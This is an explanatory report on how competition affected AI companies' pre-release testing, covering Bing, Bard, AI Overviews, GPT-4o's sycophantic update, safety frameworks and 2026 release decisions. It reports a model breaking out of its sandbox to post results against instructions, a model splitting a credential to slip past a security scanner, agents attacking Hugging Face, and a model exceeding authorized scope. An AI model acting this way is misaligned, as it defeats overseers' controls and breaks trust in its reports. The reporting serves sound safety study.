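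Microsoft could also have found the other faults without releasing the chatbot to the public. It could have checked the Gap figures in minutes. Researchers had been discussing prompt injection openly since September 2022, so testers could have tried Liu's attack. The chatbot's tendency to insist on outdated facts was described on Microsoft's own forum by early December.

Scott's defense is strongest for the long conversations. Microsoft says it learned about drift during the preview, and no known complaint from India describes a chatbot declaring its love after two hours. Still, ten employees could have held two-hour conversations in an afternoon. Testers could have found the drift by talking for longer, so "impossible" is too strong, although they might not have guessed how personal the conversation would become.

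Microsoft could learn only from the public how often people would have such conversations and how upsetting they would find them. It could have started with a strict limit on conversation length while it learned. When it imposed the five-turn limit, it said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. A similar limit on launch day would therefore have inconvenienced few people who wanted a search engine.

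## How did Google's testing change after ChatGPT?

Google had chatbots before ChatGPT but kept them from the public, partly because they often got facts wrong. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google sped up its safety reviews, and a senior manager suggested that products could launch with lower fairness scores. Google released its chatbot Bard in March 2023, although two of its reviewers had reportedly recommended against it. These events are some of the best evidence that competition weakened a company's checks. The evidence is much weaker for AI Overviews, Google's search summaries, which in 2024 included advice to put glue on pizza.

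### Why Google kept LaMDA private

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, three people told the New York Times for an investigation that also appeared in Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. In 2021 Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, and warned that people could misuse it and that it could repeat biased, hateful or misleading material. The public could try only a limited version, in an app Google opened in August 2022. Four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Google's vice president of research, Zoubin Ghahramani, said it would not be responsible for Google to let people mass-produce AI text without controls, according to *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023).

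Google had commercial reasons for caution too. "Google thinks a lot about how something can damage its reputation," LaMDA's first product manager, Gaurav Nemade, said in TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*. A single answer also leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, and it could make Google liable if the answer did harm. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) reports that employees understood both problems. (The second was a realistic worry. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews, according to Bonk (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*.)

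Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's ethical AI team until the company pushed her out in 2020, thought Google was slow because it had too little to gain from risking its reputation. If so, its restraint was likely to end once a rival threatened its main business. It might have ended anyway, since Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer, said the company had planned to release LaMDA fully by the end of 2022. But his account may be unreliable, because Google had fired him after he publicly claimed that LaMDA was conscious.

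### The code red

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, responded to ChatGPT by declaring a "code red" and asking the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, to help with its AI plans. A January 2023 New York Times report, reprinted in Deccan Herald, describes a slide presentation with more than 20 new products and a chatbot version of search, all planned for that year. Many Google executives saw ChatGPT as a threat to the company's search business, which brought in $149 billion. An analyst quoted by O'Brien disagreed, saying ChatGPT was too inaccurate, outdated and expensive to run to compete seriously in search.

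The presentation made factual accuracy and preventing misinformation priorities for the chatbot version of search. It set a lower standard for other products, for which Google would try to reduce hateful, dangerous or false output rather than prevent it. The presentation also proposed a "green lane" to shorten the reviews in which staff assessed possible harms.

Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, then met the executives on the council that reviewed its advanced technology. Jen Gennai, who ran the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles, attended. The Times reviewed a recording in which she described the meeting to her staff. By her account, Walker told the executives that releasing AI was the company's priority, asked for their concerns and said, "Let's get in line." Some replied that they would maintain safety standards.

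*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation also published by Insurance Journal, reports that Google scored products in several categories to decide whether they were ready for the public. In December 2022, Gennai told her group that products would still need 100% for child safety, but that Google might not have time to reach 99% for fairness, its term for reducing bias. She suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch.

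This comes close to the best kind of evidence, because a named manager proposed a lower standard weeks after a rival's launch to release products faster. But it is only a proposal, and the investigation doesn't show Bard's score or how a product scoring 85% would behave differently from one scoring 99%.

Google's checks were not strict before ChatGPT either. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except for those covering cloud customers and sensitive subjects such as children and biometrics. Gebru said the people who warned of harms had never had much power. Google's earlier caution therefore consisted largely of not releasing chatbots, so it is hard to compare how it tested them before and after ChatGPT.

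### The telescope error

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented the new Bing, and posted a short advertisement for it on Twitter. The advertisement showed Bard answering a question about which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope a nine-year-old might like. One of its answers was that the telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. But the Very Large Telescope in Chile took the first such picture in 2004, according to Fortune (2023), and the Webb telescope was not launched until 2021.

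A routine fact check would have caught the error in the advertisement, even without pre-launch testing of the chatbot itself. The error was a claim that something was the first of its kind. Fact-checkers look up such claims first, and NASA had published the right answer. The advertisement contained only a few claims, so somebody could have checked all of them in less than an hour.

Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February, and shares of Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by as much as 9% that day. In *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, Coulter and Bensinger report that the company lost $100 billion in market value. They also attribute the fall to a disappointing event that morning, at which Google didn't explain when or how it would add Bard to search. Investors may have been reacting to Google's slowness as much as to the mistake, which could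 have increased the pressure on it to launch. Microsoft's shares rose by about 3%. Its own demonstration had also contained errors, but the press didn't report them until the following week.

Google's spokesperson said the error showed the importance of "a rigorous testing process, something that we're kicking off this week". Google was about to give Bard to a limited group of outside "trusted testers" and combine their feedback with its internal tests. It began opening Bard to the public on 21 March, so the trusted testers had about six weeks to try it first.

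### The review of Bard

Google's employees tried Bard too, and many were unimpressed. Bloomberg saw screenshots in which one called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that it regularly gave instructions for landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third that its advice on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted a message asking Google not to launch Bard because it was "worse than useless". Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

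In March, two members of Gennai's team submitted their risk evaluation. They believed Bard was not ready, despite its safeguards, and recommended blocking the release. Two people told the Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks.

Gennai disputed this. She told the Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and "actually added more risks and harms". She said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to say whether to release it. She told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, and that they had approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google said it had made Bard a limited experiment because of these internal debates. Some employees thought that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

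The two sides disagree about whether Gennai softened the risks, but Gennai's own account shows that this review could not block a release, because reviewers were not allowed to recommend against one. Under Microsoft's older security rules, by contrast, an adviser who objected could withhold approval, and the executives who heard the appeal received the objection in writing. If the Times's sources are right, Google's leaders received a document that left out the reviewers' main conclusion, though they may have known of it anyway.

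Calling Bard an experiment also made a launch easier to justify. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders thought the public might forgive the faults of an "experiment". The label did warn users to expect mistakes, and Google limited who could use Bard at first. But it didn't make the scuba advice any safer for somebody who followed it. (Neither investigation reported that Bard's advice had injured anyone.)

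The staff complaints also help to separate the effects of launch pressure from those of new technology. Nobody knew how to stop language models from making things up, so Bard would have had this fault under any schedule. But its testers had found and reported the fault, and Google released Bard while some of them were asking for more time. Competition is the most likely reason it didn't wait.

In March 2023, the Microsoft technology executive Sam Schillace wrote to colleagues that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about faults the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a new kind of product wins in the long run, and that "sometimes the difference is measured in weeks". Google released Bard 16 weeks after ChatGPT and still recovered. In May 2026 Nick Fox, who helped create Google's search engine, said it would not have been right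 to release products sooner, because people care about accuracy. Smith (2026), in *Google’s Nick Fox on remaking its search engine*, adds that Google's quarterly revenue had reached $110 billion by then. Google's recovery suggests that Schillace exaggerated the danger of coming second, but it doesn't prove that Google could have waited much longer, since it may have recovered partly because it hurried.

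### Glue on pizza

In May 2024 Google brought everyone in the United States AI Overviews, which are summaries written by a language model and shown above the ordinary search results. Within days, users were sharing absurd ones. Fortune (2024) reported that one suggested mixing "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" into pizza sauce to keep the cheese on, and another said that eating the right rocks was good for people because they contain minerals. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* confirmed that Google was suggesting one to three rocks a day, and traced the idea to the satirical newspaper The Onion.

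These mistakes differ from Bard's telescope error, which was a claim that the facts did not support. The rock advice was in a real web page, and Google's system summarized it correctly. *AI Overviews*, Google's explanation of what went wrong, describes a language model that summarizes the top search results and links to them, much as the Bing chatbot did.

Almost nobody had written seriously about how many rocks a person should eat, a gap that Google calls a "data void". One of the few pages on the subject was an article from The Onion, which a geological software company had republished on its website. The search engine found that page, which matched the question perfectly, and the model treated the joke as advice. For a common question, such as how long to boil an egg, one joke does little harm because the search engine also finds many good pages. The glue suggestion came from a discussion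 forum, where people post jokes alongside honest advice from experience.

The rock answer was "grounded" in Microsoft's sense, because a search result supported it. A company that tests only whether its summaries match their sources will miss errors that come from the sources themselves.

### What Google tested before the launch

Google says it tested AI Overviews "extensively" before launch. It had people attack the system, evaluated it on samples of typical questions and tried it on a share of real searches. The company argues that this testing could not replace "having millions of people using the feature with many novel searches". It points out that practically nobody had asked about eating rocks before the screenshots spread, and that some users were asking nonsensical questions to produce errors.

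The argument is partly right. To use invented numbers, suppose people ask a particular odd question once in every 10 million searches, and Google tests a random sample of 100,000. The sample has about a 1% chance of including that question. But if one search in 1,000 is odd in some way, the sample will contain about 100 odd searches. Google could therefore have missed the rock question and still learned that its system handled odd questions badly.

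Google could also have tested for the fault directly by turning a few hundred headlines from The Onion into questions and checking whether the system repeated the jokes as fact. This would have taken a small team a few days. Google doesn't say whether its adversarial testers tried anything similar, how many people took part or how long they spent.

Google said its tests put the accuracy of AI Overviews "on par" with featured snippets, the extracts from web pages that it already showed above some results, but it did not give the accuracy of either. It also said it had found a violation of its content policies in fewer than one in 7 million unique searches that produced an overview. That figure covers only harmful or obscene content, so it leaves out most wrong answers and is not an error rate.

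Some of the criticism was unfair because many of the screenshots were fake, including ones with dangerous advice on depression and on smoking while pregnant. Google said those overviews never appeared.

Google made more than a dozen changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical questions, drew less on satire and humor, and relied less on forum posts where they could mislead. It also stopped showing overviews for some searches where they had not been helpful, and tightened its rules for health. These changes address types of fault, not just individual examples, but they did not fully work at first, since Fortune found in mid-June that the glue advice was still appearing. Google's head of search, Liz Reid, later told employees that the company would keep testing and fixing problems but would not hold back AI features because of occasional ones, according to Search Engine Land's *Head of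 Google Search*.

It's hard to say whether competition played a part. ChatGPT was 18 months old when AI Overviews launched, and no known document or employee's account describes managers overruling a review of the feature. According to Google's own tests, featured snippets, which it introduced long before ChatGPT, were about as accurate as AI Overviews. If that is correct, Google would have tolerated roughly this many errors without a rival. Competition may have had more influence on Google's decision to put a language model at the top of its search results at all.

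### How accurate is AI search now?

AI search still makes frequent mistakes, but the measured rate depends heavily on the questions and on what counts as a mistake. The largest test of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) carried out with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions about the news. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found a significant problem of some kind in 45% and a significant accuracy problem in 20%.

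Gemini, Google's successor to Bard, did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. That was twice the rate of the next-worst assistant, Microsoft's Copilot. Most of the difference came from sources that were missing, wrong or impossible to check. In one answer about Elon Musk, Gemini quoted a satirical Radio France program as if it were news, a year after Google's trouble with The Onion.

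The study tested Gemini as a separate assistant, not AI Overviews. Its questions also asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which most people wouldn't do. Journalists may also be especially strict about how others use their work. But the assistants were improving. On the BBC's questions alone, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in its previous study to 37%. When the EBU published its results, The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* had only an older statement from Google to quote, which said that Gemini welcomes feedback.

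The best-known test of AI Overviews is one that the AI company Oumi ran for the New York Times using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions with known answers. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* reports that 85% of the overviews were correct in October 2025, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after Google switched them to Gemini 3.

Oumi also checked whether the pages that Google cited supported everything in each overview. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports that Oumi could assess 1,609 overviews from the second round. Only 39% of these were both correct and fully supported. To compare the two models fairly, Oumi used the 158 questions for which it had usable overviews from both:

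| Overview | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 11% | 6% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% |

The newer model was right more often, but its answers were harder to check. Webb's figures show that the 37% and 56% are shares of all 158 answers; the shares of correct answers are about 42% and 60%. Search Engine Land and other outlets mistakenly describe the 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers. The fall in wrong answers amounts to only about eight of the 158 overviews, so the larger samples are better evidence that accuracy improved.

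An overview rated "unsupported" may still be true. Oumi compared each overview only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, so the support may have been elsewhere on the page. Oumi also used AI models to do the judging, although its staff checked a small sample by hand.

Google said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. The second objection is a good one, because SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model got wrong in advance, as The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* explains. The error rate should therefore be higher than for ordinary searches. The errors in SimpleQA matter less, since Webb notes that Gemini models' scores on it are within about three percentage points of their scores on a corrected version that Google made.

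The 9% error rate can't be applied to all Google searches, because not every search produces an overview or is as hard as a SimpleQA question. Search Engine Land nevertheless uses it to suggest that Google may give tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million. The Decoder asks a more useful question, whether people would have found better information from ordinary search results, but the test can't answer it.

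*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) used more realistic searches than Oumi's test. It collected overviews for 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and found that the cited pages did not support 11% of 98,020 claims, compared with about a third in Oumi's test. Easier questions probably explain some of the gap, and differences in how the researchers checked the sources may explain more of it.

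Average accuracy matters less on subjects where one bad answer can do serious harm. Google said in 2024 that it had strong safeguards for health. In July 2026 the nonprofit Common Sense Media published the results of more than 2,600 searches from children's accounts with Google's content filter on. Bonggolto (2026) reports in *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* that the AI answers included inaccurate information and poor responses to searches about mental health crises. Common Sense Media rated the risk to children "unacceptable", which Google disputed. Someone in a crisis may also be less likely than other users to open the links and check the answer.

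## Have AI companies kept their promises to test before release?

AI companies have kept some of their promises about pre-launch testing and loosened others, sometimes because a rival might not wait. Most of these promises are in safety frameworks, the companies' published policies on which tests and safeguards a model needs before training continues or the model is released. In 2025 OpenAI gave some testers only days with a new model, after spending about six months testing GPT-4. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise that it would pause development if its safeguards fell behind, even if no other company paused. But in September 2026 OpenAI canceled the release of a model that did badly in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its users and developers intend.

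### Six months for GPT-4, days for o3

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 after about six months of testing. Two years later, eight people familiar with its testing told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups had recently been given just days to evaluate its models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Some had less than a week to test o3, which OpenAI was about to release. They said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Google, Meta and xAI, The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports. One tester called the shorter tests "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

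The time allowed for testing probably affected what testers found. A GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote that it had evaluated o3 in "a relatively short time" and that a longer effort might well have found more.

The comparison with GPT-4 is a little unfair, though. Microsoft put an early version of GPT-4 into Bing five weeks before OpenAI's launch, so the public was using the model while OpenAI was still testing it. GPT-4 was also a new generation of model, whereas o3 works in much the same way as o1. OpenAI had already tested and released o1, so its testers had less to learn about o3.

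Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. He could be right, since Mozilla's search for flaws in Firefox shows how much an automated tool can find in a short time. But Mozilla's tool could confirm a flaw by triggering it, whereas nobody can safely confirm that a model would help a terrorist make a biological weapon. Automated tests of that danger mostly reuse questions that experts have already written, and writing new ones takes time.

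OpenAI had promised to test specially trained versions of its models for some kinds of misuse. A model that seems to know little about dangerous viruses might know much more after extra training on the subject, and a test of the ordinary version wouldn't reveal this. The extra training requires special data and outside experts, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed standard for such tests, and that it followed best practices and documented them openly.

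Testers also often worked on a "checkpoint", a version of the model that OpenAI kept training afterward. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models. If so, testing the checkpoints instead made little difference, but testers who have only the checkpoint can't verify OpenAI's claim.

OpenAI had never promised a particular number of weeks of testing, so the short tests alone did not break a promise. Skipping the specially trained versions came closer to breaking one. The accounts of eight people are good evidence that testing time fell. The evidence that competition was the cause is weaker, because it comes from the same unnamed people and no internal document has confirmed it. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's alignment work, made a similar complaint when he left in 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat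 to "shiny products", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*.

### Gradual release as a kind of test

OpenAI also argues in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that releasing a model gradually is a way to learn about it. "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior," OpenAI writes, so a company should start with limited access, watch closely and be ready to withdraw the model.

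OpenAI built a model to work by itself for very long periods. It did well enough on the company's existing tests for a limited number of staff to use it. In one task, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model was running in a sandbox meant to keep it from acting on the outside world. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour looking for a hole in the sandbox, found one and posted its results on GitHub.

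In another task, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model got around the scanner in steps that each looked harmless by themselves. It split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never encountered the whole credential.

OpenAI stopped its staff from using the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews the whole series of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks.

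This is a good argument for a small, closely watched first release but a weaker one for launching to everyone. OpenAI could fix these faults mainly because it limited the number of users and could stop the model at once. Even so, the test affected outsiders. OpenAI quickly withdrew the GitHub post, but several other participants had already used its method in their own entries. That did no harm, but a leaked password or a dangerous recipe would have been just as hard to take back.

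The episode also doesn't excuse short tests. The company found the faults by letting the model work for longer than its tests had allowed, which it could in principle have done before giving the model to staff.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025, two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update made the model "noticeably more sycophantic". The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

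The flattery came partly from a change in training. OpenAI trains a model by scoring its replies and adjusting it to produce higher-scoring ones. For this update, it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of replies that agree with them, so the new score rewarded agreement. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting the flattery.

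Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests had good results. So did its A/B test, which gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. But this kind of A/B test measures whether people like the model, and people often like flattery. Testing more users or running the test for longer would have measured their preferences more precisely, but not whether the model was sycophantic. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

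Some expert testers said OpenAI's updated model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy. The update had good scores, and OpenAI launched it despite these few testers' impressions. It later called this the wrong decision.

About 500 million people used ChatGPT every week at the time, so the update reached a great many of them even in three days. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* points out that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions before the update, but argues that the update made this much worse. The press continued to report such cases, and one report prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which compares OpenAI's statements on sycophancy with its actions.

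OpenAI's account doesn't mention a rival or a deadline, so the episode is poor evidence that competition shortened the tests. It shows more clearly who could delay a release. The testers who noticed something off could only advise, and the people who set the date gave more weight to the quantitative results. OpenAI then promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when the A/B test looked good, and to try some updates first on volunteers.

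### How a safety framework works

The tests in a safety framework are meant to trigger decisions. In outline, a company does the following:

1. It chooses the dangers it will test for, such as help with biological weapons or with breaking into computers.
2. It sets a threshold for each danger, meaning a level of ability at which the model could do serious harm.
3. It tests the model at set times to find out whether it has reached a threshold.
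4. If the model has, the company adds the safeguards that the framework requires for that level.
5. If the safeguards aren't ready, it delays the release or stops developing the model.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that several companies' frameworks include conditions for halting development and rules on when to test and who oversees the process. Many also promise to test in a way that does not underestimate the model's abilities, which is the purpose of the specially trained versions. In 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* included "being prepared to pause development or deployment" if safeguards were missing in its description of good practice. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

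OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had worked out what those safeguards should be.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The group has less power than Microsoft's security advisers had in 2012, because those advisers could withhold approval. But under the framework, leadership does at least receive a safety recommendation.

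### Clauses for when a rival goes first

In February 2025 OpenAI (2025) assured governments that it "remains committed" to the promises it had made at earlier summits. Two months later it changed its framework so that it may lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

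There is some logic to this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon, and that a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards block only 60%. A criminal whom OpenAI's model refuses can now use the rival's. OpenAI's safeguards still block some honest scientists' questions by mistake, but they prevent fewer attacks than before.

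This lets the company with the weakest safeguards influence everyone else's. In the example, OpenAI could lower its figure to 61% and still be more protective than the rival. It would first have to judge that the extra risk was small, but it would make that judgment itself, while losing customers to a less restricted product. The reasoning also fails if the criminal doesn't know about the rival's model or can't get access to it.

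The public announcement is the most useful condition, because outsiders would learn that the standard had been lowered. Google's February 2025 framework is vaguer. It makes Google's adoption of some protections depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones. Anthropic's October 2024 framework let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the danger and urged the US government to act.

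In its new framework, OpenAI also stopped requiring tests of specially trained versions of most models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the company had left this out of its list of changes. Four days before the framework was published, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI wasn't doing those tests on its newer models, so the change brought the company's promise closer to what it was already doing.

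### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The promise did not depend on what rivals did, except in an extreme emergency.

Anthropic revised the policy several times. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* lists a change on 14 May 2025 that weakened the rules on protecting a model from theft by narrowing the kinds of insider the company had to guard against. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied those rules. It did so as a precaution, without having established that the model was dangerous enough to need them.

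In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally. The new version of its policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still says it will delay development if it believes it is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for reducing them.

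Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy was competition. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models while its competitors continued. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if careful companies pause, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do useful safety research on the best models. Anthropic also said that tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no single company could achieve some of the strongest protections against theft.

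The claim that a pause by one lab would help nobody is probably too strong. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone still lowers the chance of catastrophe, though much less than a common rule would. In Tan's model, caution by one competitor achieves nothing. Anthropic's position depends on a model like Tan's being closer to the truth, and the company has a commercial interest in believing that it is.

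Critics also object that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic kept the promise while its models were too weak to trigger it, and removed it when they were becoming strong enough. Chris Painter of METR, who had read an early draft of the new policy, thought it showed that methods for assessing risk weren't keeping up with the models. He worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow slowly, with no single moment that caused alarm.

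Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of safety, and that rivals copy its good practices. When recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of one of these practices, those companies become more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but suspects that some recruits say it to fit in. He also argues that Anthropic makes rivals hurry by racing against them, and that the standards it encourages them to copy are still far too low.

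Anthropic was not the only company to loosen its policy. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports an outside review that found the leading companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols". Anthropic's change is the clearest evidence about competition, because the company cited its rivals as a reason. But the change concerns what Anthropic does after a worrying test result, and the company did not stop testing its models.

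### Restricted and canceled releases in 2026

Two months after dropping the promise, Anthropic withheld its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The company offered it only to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and patch flaws before criminals had a similar tool. (This is the model that Mozilla used on Firefox.) Anthropic gave up sales to the public but gained a great deal of publicity and some very large customers.

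OpenAI soon planned a similar restricted release of a cybersecurity model, according to gentic.news. It seems to have copied a rival's caution, unlike the players in the laboratory race described earlier, who copied their rivals' risks. OpenAI may have done so because the first company had shown that customers would accept a restricted release.

Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, reports that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and to have access approved customer by customer.

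That summer, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, also reports early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

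The framework called for a halt at the Critical level, so by pausing, OpenAI appears to have kept its promise, at least in part. But eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI had admitted the framework was outdated and was rewriting it at the same time. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that less than three weeks later, the company had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity. The safeguards may have been good enough, but outsiders could hardly judge, because OpenAI was writing the standard, applying it and preparing the launch all at once.

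The strongest example of a test stopping a launch came on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorized and on reporting what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. It sometimes went beyond its task without asking and tried to use outside tools in unsafe ways.

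OpenAI made this decision to put testing first even though its annual developer conference was the next day, when a new model would have been especially welcome. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes the pressure this put on OpenAI and Anthropic to keep offering better models.

Several things made the decision easier, however. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks before, so it already had a new product to sell. Anthropic's leaders had just called on companies to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had supported the idea, so rivals may have seemed less likely to rush ahead. After the Hugging Face attack, another model that exceeded its instructions could also have been very damaging. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

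Scientists outside OpenAI welcomed the cancellation. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it odd that anyone would debate whether to sell such a car. Fazl Barez of Oxford said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He warned that training a model to pass the tests it had failed would not necessarily fix the underlying problem.

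OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the rules that followed. Its most advanced models train without live internet access, a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds, and each model needs a review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. OpenAI says these stricter rules are slowing its releases. That is plausible after the cancellation, but the company has not published the schedule it would otherwise have followed.

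OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to document a model's safety before continuing frontier training. Ideally, they would do this with a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it can't yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are for aircraft.

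### Published tests of Chinese models

All of these examples come from American companies, which publish much more about their tests than Chinese ones do. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that only 31 had a published safety result for that model. Nine of these, or 1.1% of all the models examined, had one by launch day. For 813 models, the researchers found no safety disclosure at all.

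The count covers only what companies published. They may have tested many of these models privately, and Chinese rules require security assessments for many public chatbots. Counting every release also makes the share look low if many were small variants of models the company had already tested, or early models that could do little harm. American companies sometimes publish late too. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later.

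Even so, when a rival publishes no test results, other companies can't tell whether it tested its model. An American company that wants to use the rival's weak safeguards as a reason to lower its own may assume the rival didn't test, and cut its own testing for no reason.

### Which promises held

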